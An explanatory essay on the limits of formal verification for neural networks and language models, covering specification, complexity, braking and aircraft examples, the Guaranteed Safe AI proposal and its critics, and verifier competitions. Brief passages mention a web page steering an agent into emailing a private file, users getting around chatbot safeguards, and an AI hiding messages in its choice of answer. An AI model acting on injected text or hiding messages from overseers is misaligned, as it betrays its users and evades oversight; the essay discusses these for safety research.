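# The limits of formal verification for neural language models

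## What formal verification needs before it can start

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every allowed input. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers use it to find bugs and security holes. Over the past decade, researchers have tried to extend it to neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers fitted to data rather than from instructions a person wrote. Language models, the networks inside chatbots, are among the hardest to verify, and much of the difficulty arises before any proof begins.

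Every formal verification problem is to determine whether a system S satisfies a property Φ in an environment E. For a lift, S is the program that controls the motor and the doors, E is every sequence of button presses and sensor readings that could reach the program, and Φ is the condition that the doors stay shut between floors. A verifier is a program that takes descriptions of all three and returns a yes or a no. A no usually comes with a counterexample, a concrete input or run on which the property fails, such as an order of button presses that opens the doors between floors. Some verifiers also attach to a yes a proof that other software can check. The verifier works only from descriptions of the lift and its surroundings, so a proof applies to the real lift only as far as those descriptions are accurate.

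### The requirement on S, E and Φ

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) says that formal verification requires, at a minimum, being able to write S, E and Φ in formalisms that ideally have decision procedures, and that these procedures must be efficient. A formalism is a language with exact rules of meaning, such as a logic, a set of linear constraints or an automaton (a machine with a list of states and rules for moving between them). A decision procedure is an algorithm that always stops with a correct yes or no for every question in a given formalism. A later revision of the paper (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2020) describes efficiency as ideal too, instead of required, and warns that even a good representation of the three inputs is hard to construct.

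Three conditions sit inside that one requirement, and each can fail while the others hold.

Formal verification needs an exact statement of the property to be proved. An elevator's requirement that "the doors stay shut between floors" can be written as a condition on two sensor values, but nobody knows how to write "the answer is polite" as an exact condition on strings of words. Seshia and colleagues met the same obstacle in automatic braking, where a network has to pick out pedestrians in a camera image and formally defining a pedestrian is "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

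The question must also be decidable, and even a precisely stated question may not be. For example, engineers can precisely describe hybrid systems, which combine switches with continuously changing quantities, such as a thermostat and the temperature of a room. Yet even for linear hybrid systems, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the system will ever reach a given state. Seshia and colleagues expected many questions about AI systems to be undecidable too. They saw two options: restrict the problem to a class that is tractable and still realistic, or accept a method that sometimes gives no answer or a wrong one.

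If there are finitely many allowed inputs, S always halts on each of them, and a program can check Φ on a single run, then trying every input is a decision procedure. However, this may take too much computation to be practical.

### Sound and complete verifiers

Practical verifiers can often return "unknown" as well as "true" or "false". Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define soundness and completeness for such verifiers. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it returns true, and complete if it returns true whenever the property holds. A program that searches for failures and returns true if it finds none is complete, because it cannot find a failure where none exists, but it is unsound, because it may miss one. A program that always returns unknown is sound, because it never returns true, but it is useless.

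Verifiers for neural networks commonly keep soundness and give up completeness. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* explains the usual reasoning. Let $f$ be the network, $X$ the set of allowed inputs and $Y$ the set of acceptable outputs. The goal is to prove $f(X) \subseteq Y$. Because the exact set $f(X)$ has a complicated shape, the verifier pushes ranges of values through the network layer by layer to compute a simpler, larger set $B$ that is guaranteed to contain it. If $B$ lies inside $Y$, then so does $f(X)$. If part of $B$ falls outside $Y$, that part may include an unacceptable output, or it may include only points that the network never produces from inputs in $X$.

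For example, let $f(x) = x - x/2$, with $x$ between 0 and 1, so the true outputs run from 0 to 0.5. A verifier that treats the two terms separately finds that $x$ lies in $[0, 1]$ and $x/2$ in $[0, 0.5]$, and concludes that the difference lies in $[-0.5, 1]$. From this range it can prove that the output never exceeds 2, but not that it never exceeds 0.6, though both are true. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of networks, calls this inconclusive result a "don't know" state.

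A verifier can also cut the input range into pieces and bound each piece separately. In the toy case, five pieces of width 0.2 are enough, because the largest upper bound is then exactly 0.6. Szász and colleagues describe this scheme, called branch and bound, as a way to get sound and complete verification out of sound steps that each take little computation. However, the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs. A network with 100 input numbers, each cut in five, would have about $10^{70}$ pieces. Stopping early with an "unknown" is often better, because the user only misses a proof that might have existed, whereas a false "true" can put a faulty system into service.

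Seshia and colleagues note that a model of the environment E that includes more behaviour than can really occur still supports sound proofs, and is easier to write than an exact one. However, it can produce spurious counterexamples, which are failures in situations that never arise.

Soundness is relative to the S that somebody wrote down, whichever algorithm the verifier uses. Verifiers usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round. For example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ evaluates to 0 in single precision, a common number format, and to 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues proved that bounds on the real-number network need not hold for the deployed network, and that the order in which a machine adds terms can be enough to break them.

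### How hard a question can be

Complexity theory sorts questions by how the work of answering them grows with their length. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. Theorists count such algorithms as efficient, and P is the class of yes-or-no questions that have one.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can check a list of 300 names by looking up only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. The general problem, for groups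 of any size, is NP-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in the class.

A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly. Suppose a wedding planner claims that no seating at three large tables can keep all the feuding guests apart. One seating plan that keeps them apart refutes the claim, but confirming it seems to require, in general, working through the possible plans in some clever order. Verification often has this form, because a single bad input refutes "Φ holds for every input", while there may be no comparably short proof that it is true.

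A tiling problem illustrates the larger classes. A tiler has a catalogue of square tiles with coloured edges and an unlimited supply of each. The tiles may not be turned, and touching edges must match. The question is whether the tiler can cover a square floor, a billion tiles on each side, with a given tile in one corner. The question is short because a billion takes only ten digits to write, but the witness for a "yes" is the finished floor, which has $10^{18}$ tiles. NEXPTIME is the class of questions in which a "yes" may need a witness exponentially longer than the question, and this tiling problem is among the hardest in the class.

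Now the customer wants a corridor that is a billion tiles wide and any length, with one given tile at the start and another at the end. Someone checking it row by row only has to remember the latest row. But with ten kinds of tile, the number of possible rows has about a billion digits, so the shortest corridor that works may be astronomically long. Deciding whether such a corridor exists is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that an algorithm can solve with an exponential amount of memory.

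If the floor extends forever in all directions, the question becomes undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm can determine for every catalogue whether its tiles will cover the floor. Particular catalogues can still be easy to decide. For example, copies of a single tile with four red edges will cover the floor.

Theorems support the upper end of this scale. Neither the billion-tile floor nor the corridor, as general problems, has a polynomial-time algorithm, and the endless floor has no algorithm at all. The lower end rests only on a widely held belief. On 3 December 2026 Fortnow still described P versus NP as open, and as the biggest open problem in mathematics. Most computer scientists expect P and NP to differ, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026), which also quotes the theorist Scott Aaronson's feeling that a proof "is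 not far". Fortnow does not expect to live to see one. A proof in November that two algebraic counterparts of P and NP differ does not settle the original question, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The claim that NP and co-NP differ is also an assumption, since proving it would prove that P and NP differ.

Such assumptions can fail. For decades, many hardness results rested on the exponential-time hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of making a certain kind of logical formula true. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. The Computational Complexity blog's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports OpenAI's proof that this is false because there is an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*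 (2026), on the same blog, Bill Gasarch counts it as one of three favourite hardness assumptions to fall within about a month. Any older claim that a verification problem takes exponential time "assuming the exponential-time hypothesis" has therefore lost its support, though it may still be true. The new algorithm is still far from polynomial time, and it does not speed up every problem in NP.

All these classes describe the worst case. Fortnow points out that P and NP could differ while solvers for logical formulas work well on the problems people care about. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he predicts that no version of the new algorithm will beat the search method that practical solvers use. So a hardness theorem rules out a verifier that is fast and correct on every question of a given kind, but not one that is fast on many of them.

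### What a language model computes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most models use a design called the transformer. It begins with a table that assigns each token a list of numbers, called an embedding. The network also uses the token's position. A stack of layers then revises these lists. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information between tokens. For each token, the network computes positive weights for that token and the ones before it. The weights add up to one, and the network uses them to blend information from those tokens into the current token's list. Another step transforms each list separately.

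After the last layer the network turns the final token's list into a score $z_i$ for every entry $i$ in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A surrounding program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until it picks a token that marks the end. The program can sample, which means picking at random according to the network's probabilities, or it can always take the most probable token, which makes the output repeatable, at least in exact arithmetic.

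The choice between them matters for Φ. The exponential function is never zero, so in exact arithmetic every token has some chance of coming next. Under plain sampling, "the model never writes this sentence" is therefore false for every such model and every sentence that fits within its length limit. To get a property that could be true, one has to either bound a probability or include in S a rule that excludes unlikely tokens.

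E looks simpler, because one can define it as all prompts up to a certain length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of prompts of exactly 20 tokens, perhaps a sentence or so of English, is

$$50{,}000^{20} = 5^{20} \times 10^{80} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{93},$$

or about $10^{94}$. A machine that checked a billion prompts a second would need some $3 \times 10^{77}$ years. If the model's answers have a maximum length and a program can check Φ on each one, the question is decidable by brute force, and brute force is hopeless. Most of these prompts are gibberish, and one would like to leave them out, but "prompts that a person might plausibly type" is no easier to formalise than politeness.

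Testing avoids the problem by sampling. If a developer draws a million prompts at random from some source and the model handles all of them correctly, standard statistics gives 95% confidence that the failure rate on that source is below about three in a million. If the source were all 20-token prompts, equally likely, there could still be nearly $3 \times 10^{88}$ failures, and an attacker will search for them rather than sample at random. A proof rules out every failure, but it cannot check prompts one by one. It has to cover enormous sets of prompts in a single step, as the range $[0, 1]$ covered infinitely many values of $x$ in the toy case. Testing still has the advantage that it can run the deployed network itself, rounding errors included.

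## Automatic braking and the problem of modelling the environment

Seshia and colleagues illustrate many of their ideas with an automatic emergency brake. A camera films the road ahead of a car, and a neural network classifies the objects in each picture. A controller, an ordinary program, uses the network's output to determine whether to brake. Braking changes the car's speed and so changes the next picture. The system S is this whole loop. The environment E is everything around it, including other vehicles, pedestrians, the road surface and the driver. The property Φ is that the moving car always keeps a safe distance from every other object.

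For the network alone, the obvious requirement is "report a pedestrian whenever the picture shows one". A picture in their example has 1,000 by 600 pixels with three colour values each, so there are $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ possible pictures, a number with over four million digits. A formal definition would have to sort all of them by whether they show a pedestrian, including pictures of someone on a scooter, a pair of legs under a van door, and a life-size photograph of a footballer on the side of a bus. People settle such cases by looking, and nobody has managed to write down how they do it. Developers usually work from pictures that people have labelled, but the labels give the right answer only for those pictures. Replacing the neural network with a hand-written recogniser would not help either, as Seshia and colleagues point out, because the definition would still be missing.

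### From a safe distance to a requirement on the network

Seshia and colleagues therefore start by specifying how the whole car should behave. The specification Φ requires the distance to the nearest object to exceed some margin δ at every moment, which is easy to write because distance is a number. One can then derive from Φ what the network has to do.

Take a car that is heading for a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Half a second passes between the picture and the moment the brakes bite, and the brakes then slow the car by 8 m/s every second. It stops after

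$$20 \times 0.5 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 8} = 10 + 25 = 35 \text{ metres.}$$

The network therefore has to report the obstacle while it is still at least 35 metres away, plus the margin δ. It can still make many mistakes. If the camera takes ten pictures a second, the car moves 2 metres between pictures. Suppose the obstacle comes into view at 60 metres. The network can miss it in twelve pictures in a row, as long as it reports it in the thirteenth, at 36 metres. It can also mistake a pedestrian for a dustbin, because the car brakes for both. A further requirement has to limit false reports, because if the network reported an obstacle in every picture, the car would be safe but would never move.

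The requirement no longer mentions pedestrians, but somebody still has to specify which pictures show an obstacle 36 metres ahead. Seshia and colleagues describe each scene by a short list of meaningful quantities, such as the colours of the cars and the time of day. A renderer, a program that draws scenes, turns the list into a picture. Searching through a few such quantities takes far less work than searching through 1.8 million colour values. However, the results cover only scenes that the renderer can draw, so somebody still has to decide whether it should include details such as the legs under the van door.

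*Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Seshia, 2021) describes such a search. The software computes the smallest value of distance minus δ over a simulated drive. A negative value means a violation, and an optimiser keeps changing the scene to push the value down. In one scenario, a car had to change lanes once it came within 15 metres of a broken-down vehicle, and the search found a case in which the network estimated a distance of 30 metres as 14.5. Engineers can then retrain the network on such images or redesign the controller to tolerate the error. As with any search for failures, finding none does not prove that there are none.

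The search also depends on how well the simulator matches the road. Seshia's group ran 1,294 simulations of a self-driving car turning right while a pedestrian crosses, and about 2% violated the safety property. They then replayed seven selected cases on a test track, with a robotic platform moving the pedestrian dummy. Of the runs that were safe in simulation, 93.5% were safe on the track, and none ended in a collision. Of those that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were unsafe on the track. In this small sample of cases, the model of E missed some unsafe runs and wrongly predicted that some safe runs would be unsafe.

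### Why the road resists modelling

Rain can lengthen the stopping distance even if the software stays the same. If a wet road halves the deceleration to 4 m/s², the car needs 10 + 50 = 60 metres to stop, and the network has to detect the obstacle in the first picture.

If E included every possible behaviour, the proofs would remain sound, but the verifier would reject every braking system, good or bad. When any pedestrian can step off the kerb at any moment, the model always contains a run in which someone appears 10 metres in front of a car that needs 35 metres to stop. Seshia and colleagues expect this approach to produce so many spurious failures that verification becomes useless in practice.

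They suggest using probabilities wherever someone can estimate them reliably, and leaving the rest open. In a Markov decision process, for example, some steps follow known probabilities and others are free choices, for which the verifier can assume the worst case. The probabilities can also be ranges. Suppose the data show only that someone steps out too close to the car between once in ten million kilometres and once in a million. Over 10,000 kilometres, the risk is then between about 0.1% and 1%. The drawback is that Φ weakens from "never" to "rarely", and somebody has to defend the numbers, since a range estimated in one city may be wrong in another.

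Probabilities do not help with facts that nobody thought to include. When engineers verify a device driver, the small program that operates a printer or a disk, they know every way the outside world can affect it. A car observes its surroundings only through noisy sensors, and its designers will have missed some of the things that matter. Seshia and colleagues propose using an algorithm to analyse S and find assumptions about E that would be enough to guarantee Φ. The car then monitors those assumptions while it drives and acts when one fails.

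For the brake, the assumptions might be that the tyres can deliver 8 m/s² and that nothing enters the lane less than 35 metres ahead. The car can estimate grip from wheel slip, and on a wet road it can slow to about 53 km/h, which brings the stopping distance back to 35 metres. The assumption about the lane is much harder to monitor, because the car would have to detect anything entering the lane with the same camera and network that the proof was meant to cover, and by then it would be too late to stop. This remedy therefore yields a conditional proof, and it needs a monitor that reacts in time and a fallback that works. Seshia and colleagues say early results show that the approach is feasible in simple cases.

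Handwritten models of human behaviour miss much of its variety, and models learned from data depend on which features the designers chose to record. Seshia and colleagues propose that experts write a template, fill it in with data from people in driving simulators, and keep updating it on the road. But a proof made before the car left the factory used the old version of the environment model E, so it may no longer hold after an update.

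### What surrounds a language model

E can consist of prompts alone only if the system is a bare chatbot and Φ concerns only the text of its answer. Many language models now work inside programs that carry out what they write. These programs run commands, open web pages and send emails, and they add the results to the next prompt. The model's output therefore affects its later input, as in the car, and E includes users, files, websites and other people's software.

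The environment is even harder to model when a language model acts on a computer than when a car brakes on a road. Deleting a folder called "old" may be harmless on one computer but destroy the only copy of someone's thesis on another, and the prompt may contain nothing that distinguishes the two cases. If E allows a web page to contain any text, it probably includes a page that makes the model email a private file to a stranger. On the road, such a rare event could be given a tiny probability, but someone may be writing that page on purpose. Its frequency in past data is therefore a poor guide, and a warning about it is not really a false alarm.

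Restricting the tools is easier. If the mail program sends only to addresses on a fixed list, no mail goes to any other address, whatever the model writes. Proving this requires a description of the mail program, but not of the internet.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose seventeen authors include Seshia, proposes extending this kind of control to outcomes in the world. The proposal uses a world model, which mathematically describes what would happen after a given output from the AI, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes. A verifier then produces a guarantee, ideally a proof that outsiders can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. In the terms used so far, the world model is E and the specification is Φ.

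S can be the AI itself or one of its outputs, such as a plan for running a power grid. When S is a plan, it takes effect only if the verifier approves it, and nobody needs to understand the network that produced it. This matters for large language models because the approach then does not require proving anything about their billions of parameters.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety they would give. A black-box simulator trained on data ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. One system can mix grades, with rigorous models of its sensors and looser ones of society. To model people, they suggest listing possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to show that the system is safe under all of them. The same approach produces useless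 alarms on the road, so it works only if one can justify using a fairly small set of behaviours.

The guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is 99% for ten steps but 37% for a thousand. Partly for this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited period and then verifying it again.

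They begin by arguing that testing is unreliable. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A self-driving car may cover a million miles without trouble, but that record no longer shows that the car is safe if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. Bridge engineers faced a similar problem. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

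They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty. They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. They add that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They conclude that if no model is accurate enough to ensure that an AI meets some specification, presumably nothing else can ensure it either.

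The argument from dangerous AI is weaker than it looks. It implies that an AI can make accurate predictions, but not that people could have a model they can read and audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate. The verifier also needs a model that is right about every plan it approves, while an attacker needs only one plan that works.

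Guaranteeing that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on many different facts about the person who follows it. One could instead require that the AI never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then someone would have to extract its beliefs from a black box.

### Dickson's critique and the replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that engineers have no complete symbolic description of the physical world. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers had used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but they had no proof about the landing itself. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions,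 and such proofs do not address the other 80%.

Dickson's main example is a guarantee that a machine that makes DNA will never produce anything harmful. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has some 36 trillion cells. Even with perfect rules, the simulation would need a starting state. Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take a billion terabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem of determining the starting state in a footnote and propose to infer it cautiously from data.

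Dickson also doubts that AI will make the plan work. AI is getting better at finding proofs, but the hard part is the modelling and specification that must be done first. And a user who receives a proof about a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether the proof describes the system that is answering.

One reply is that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than the proposal makes. Martinez Suñe points out that the guarantee can be a nonzero upper bound on the probability of harm. Dickson answered that a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen is little comfort, especially when people will try to misuse the machine, and that even a weak bound would probably require almost as much modelling as a strong one.

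Nora Ammann, another of the seventeen authors, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a world model has to be correct but not exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, for example, does not need the exact current temperature. For the virus, Ammann would model whether any of its proteins could interact with any protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. If none could, the virus cannot infect anyone, and there is no need to simulate a human body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that the wider defence system built on it is beyond current capabilities.

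This is a good answer to the demand for whole-body simulation. It replaces "harmful" with a narrower property, "able to enter a human cell", but somebody still has to show that the protein model never misses a dangerous pair. Steve Omohundro, also an author of the proposal, narrows the task further in a comment under Ammann's post. A biosafety board would keep a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. That seems much more achievable, because the board would judge the biology and the proof would not have to cover it.

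Ammann agrees with the critics about conversation and does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is so open a domain that specifying safety in it "seems intractable". A clever AI could hide a message in its choice among several acceptable answers, so Ammann would also require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A chatbot's 20-token reply, from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, can convey about 312 bits. Chatbots could rarely meet this proof requirement, because few questions people ask them have exactly one correct wording as an answer.

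Zac Hatfield-Dodds was at the workshop where the proposal took shape and turned down co-authorship. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that the time would be better spent working out specific threats, and in the comments under Ammann's post calls the programme "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. Another commenter asks how anyone would produce a sound model of human psychology that errs on the safe side. A third suggests assuming that people can safely receive some small number of bits from the AI, but admits that nobody knows the number.

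### The programme in 2026

The British research agency ARIA has been funding an attempt at this through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme, whose first director was Dalrymple. The programme was meant to produce a shared language and platform in which people could write world models and specifications and check proofs, and to develop the machine learning that the approach would need. In June 2025 ARIA called for a single team to lead the main phase of the machine learning work, with a budget that DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists as £18 million.

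ARIA stopped the selection that November, shortly before applications closed. ARIA (2025) explained that frontier models were improving so fast that many of the capabilities would soon arrive anyway, which made a dedicated team much less valuable. It moved the money and effort to the language and tools. ARIA based this decision on expected AI progress, not on Dickson's argument that the difficulty lay in the modelling.

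Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director. In the second version of the thesis, Ammann writes that the original, from early 2024, set out to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields. ARIA has since turned the programme towards practical applications, probably beginning with cybersecurity and microelectronics. It is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs about software and hardware in real use. ARIA says the projects' aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. It also accepts further funding applications each quarter and expects to fund a small number of them.

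E is unusually easy to write down in these fields, because a program runs on a processor with a published set of instructions. But it can still be incomplete. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. In one such attack, Rowhammer, a program repeatedly reads certain memory cells until bits in neighbouring cells flip. The proofs had assumed that memory keeps what a program stores in it.

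## Aircraft collision avoidance and the reach of neural-network verifiers

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. It tracks one other aircraft, the intruder, and issues one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. Its designers first stored the advisories in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for a flight computer. They later trained 45 small neural networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Together, the networks approximate the table in a few megabytes.

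Unlike the braking network, which takes an image, each of these networks takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network returns a score for each advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Guy Katz and colleagues, in *Reluplex* (2017), wrote down ten properties that the networks should have. The third concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the drone:

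$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800, \quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06, \quad \psi \ge 3.10, \quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980, \quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960$$

Here ρ is the distance in feet, and θ is the angle in radians between the drone's course and the line to the intruder. ψ is the angle between the two courses, so a value of π (about 3.14) means they are exactly opposite. The speeds are in feet per second. For every such input, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

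That fully defines E and Φ, and S is a list of about 13,000 numbers for each network. None of the three depends on judgement, so this case meets the requirement that the braking network could not. The property is modest, though, because it covers only moments when the two aircraft are closing at more than 1,900 feet per second and will meet in under a second, too late for a turn to help much. A proof would show that the network gives sensible advice at those moments. Proving that the drone avoids collisions would also require a model of how both aircraft move after each advisory.

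### From neurons to linear constraints

Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0, z)$, a function known as ReLU. Either $z \ge 0$ and the output is $z$, or $z \le 0$ and the output is 0. Choosing one of these cases for every neuron reduces the network to a set of linear equations and inequalities. Standard algorithms can then efficiently determine whether any allowed input fits those choices and violates Φ. But 300 neurons allow $2^{300}$ combinations of choices, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

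Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a guess about which neurons are active can be checked by solving one set of linear constraints. It is as hard as any problem in NP because a ReLU network can encode a logical formula. For example, the clause "a or b or not c", with 1 for true and 0 for false, can be encoded by a neuron that computes $\max(0, c - a - b)$. This neuron outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true, so the network can count the false clauses. The expression $x - \max(0, 2x - 1)$ is zero at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and positive in between, so a second output can be positive whenever a variable is strictly between 0 and 1. Some input makes both outputs zero exactly when some assignment makes the formula true.

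The aircraft networks turned out to be far easier to verify than the worst case. In 2017, the checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Developers of verifiers now compete on the same networks every year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, under a limit of 116 seconds per question. The competition also included 100 networks that encode logical formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools answered correctly on all of them.

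### Bounds and splits

The best tools avoid most of the guesses by first computing bounds on each neuron's sum $z$ over all allowed inputs. They need to guess only when those bounds allow both positive and negative values.

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show the method. Let $x$ lie between −1 and 1, and let

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x - 0.5), \quad y = h_1 - h_2.$$

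The property to prove is $y \le 0.6$. It is true, because $y$ is 0 for negative $x$, rises to 0.5 and stays there.

Plain ranges can't prove it because they put $h_1$ in $[0, 1]$ and $h_2$ in $[0, 0.5]$, which only shows that $y$ is at most 1. This bound combines the largest $h_1$, which occurs at $x = 1$, with the smallest $h_2$, which occurs only when $x$ is at most 0.5.

A better method bounds each neuron by straight lines in $x$, so that the verifier can keep track of what the two neurons have in common. Between −1 and 1, $h_1$ never rises above the line $(x+1)/2$, which joins its end points, and $h_2$ never falls below the line $(x - 0.5)/2$. Therefore

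$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} - \frac{x-0.5}{2} = 0.75.$$

This is closer, but still above 0.6. Any slope between 0 and 1 for the lower line gives a sound bound, and one half is the best choice here. A real network may have thousands of such slopes, and the verifier can tune them with the same kind of optimisation that trains networks.

The verifier now splits on the first neuron. If $x \le 0$, both neurons output 0, so $y = 0$. If $x \ge 0$, then $h_1 = x$ and $h_2$ is at least $x - 0.5$, so $y \le x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$. The output is below 0.6 in both cases, which completes the proof. The second neuron's state was also uncertain, but the verifier didn't need to split on it.

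Branch and bound repeats this step on every piece that is still unproved. When a network has only five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, a tool can split the input ranges. For images, which have thousands of inputs, tools usually split on neurons instead. A graphics processor can bound many pieces at once. Most tools also look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof.

The toy proof is also easy to check. If some $x \ge 0$ gave $y > 0.6$, then $x - h_2 > 0.6$. But $h_2 - x \ge -0.5$, and adding the two inequalities gives $0 > 0.1$. Farkas's lemma guarantees that whenever linear constraints contradict each other, some weighted sum of them gives a plainly false inequality like this one. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues used the lemma in an independent checker for proofs from Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. The proof supplies the weights, so the checker only has to multiply and add. VNN-COMP does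 not yet require such proofs, but Ladner and colleagues name them as a long-term goal.

### What attention adds

The straight-line method works well for ReLU because the function consists of two straight pieces, but attention, the step that mixes information between tokens, has no such pieces. To compute how strongly one token draws on another, a transformer multiplies numbers derived from the first by numbers derived from the second. If the input is uncertain, so are both factors, and they often depend on the same input.

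If $u$ lies between 1 and 3, each factor of $u(4 - u)$ also lies between 1 and 3. A verifier that treats the factors separately computes bounds of 1 and 9, but the product's true range is 3 to 4.

The transformer then applies softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Suppose a token combines the values of two others, with scores that can each be anything from −1 to 1. Each weight then lies between about 0.12 and 0.88. If both tokens have the value 10, their weighted average is 10, whatever the weights. A verifier that doesn't account for the weights adding up to one can only bound the average between 2.4 and 17.6. The next layer starts from that range and multiplies it by other ranges, so the error grows with depth.

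Splitting also helps less with products and exponentials than with ReLU. Once a verifier fixes the sign of a ReLU neuron's input, the neuron is exactly linear, and there are only finitely many signs to fix. Products and exponentials stay curved on every piece, however small. More splits tighten the bounds, but the verifier may never prove a property that only just holds.

In *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), Zhouxing Shi and colleagues built the first verifier for attention by deriving straight-line bounds for its products and for softmax. They applied it to classifiers of up to three layers that label a review as positive or negative, and proved that the label stayed the same when the embeddings of one or two words varied within a range. In *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021), Gregory Bonaert and colleagues tracked more of the dependencies, including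 that the attention weights add up to one. On average, they could prove the label stable over ranges 28 times as wide as earlier methods could.

Both papers prove local robustness, meaning that the network gives the same answer for every input close to a given one. Many of the competition's image benchmarks use the same property. Typically, each colour value may change by one step on the scale from 0 to 255. For a picture with 3,072 values, one proof can then cover $3^{3072}$ pictures, or about $10^{1466}$. Local robustness doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian, because it refers only to one labelled photograph and its near copies. For the same reason, a proof about one photograph implies nothing about a different one.

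### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP 2026. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions in all, each with its own time limit, often around 100 seconds. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, developed by several American universities and RWTH Aachen, settled 3,164 questions, or 94%. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) also ranked it first the year before, among only seven tools. Vibecheck, a newcomer that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak made in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, came second in 2026 with 3,108. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, was third with 2,679. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that searches for counterexamples and computes straight-line bounds but never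 splits, settled 1,551, so the more elaborate methods of the top two tools roughly doubled the number of questions settled.

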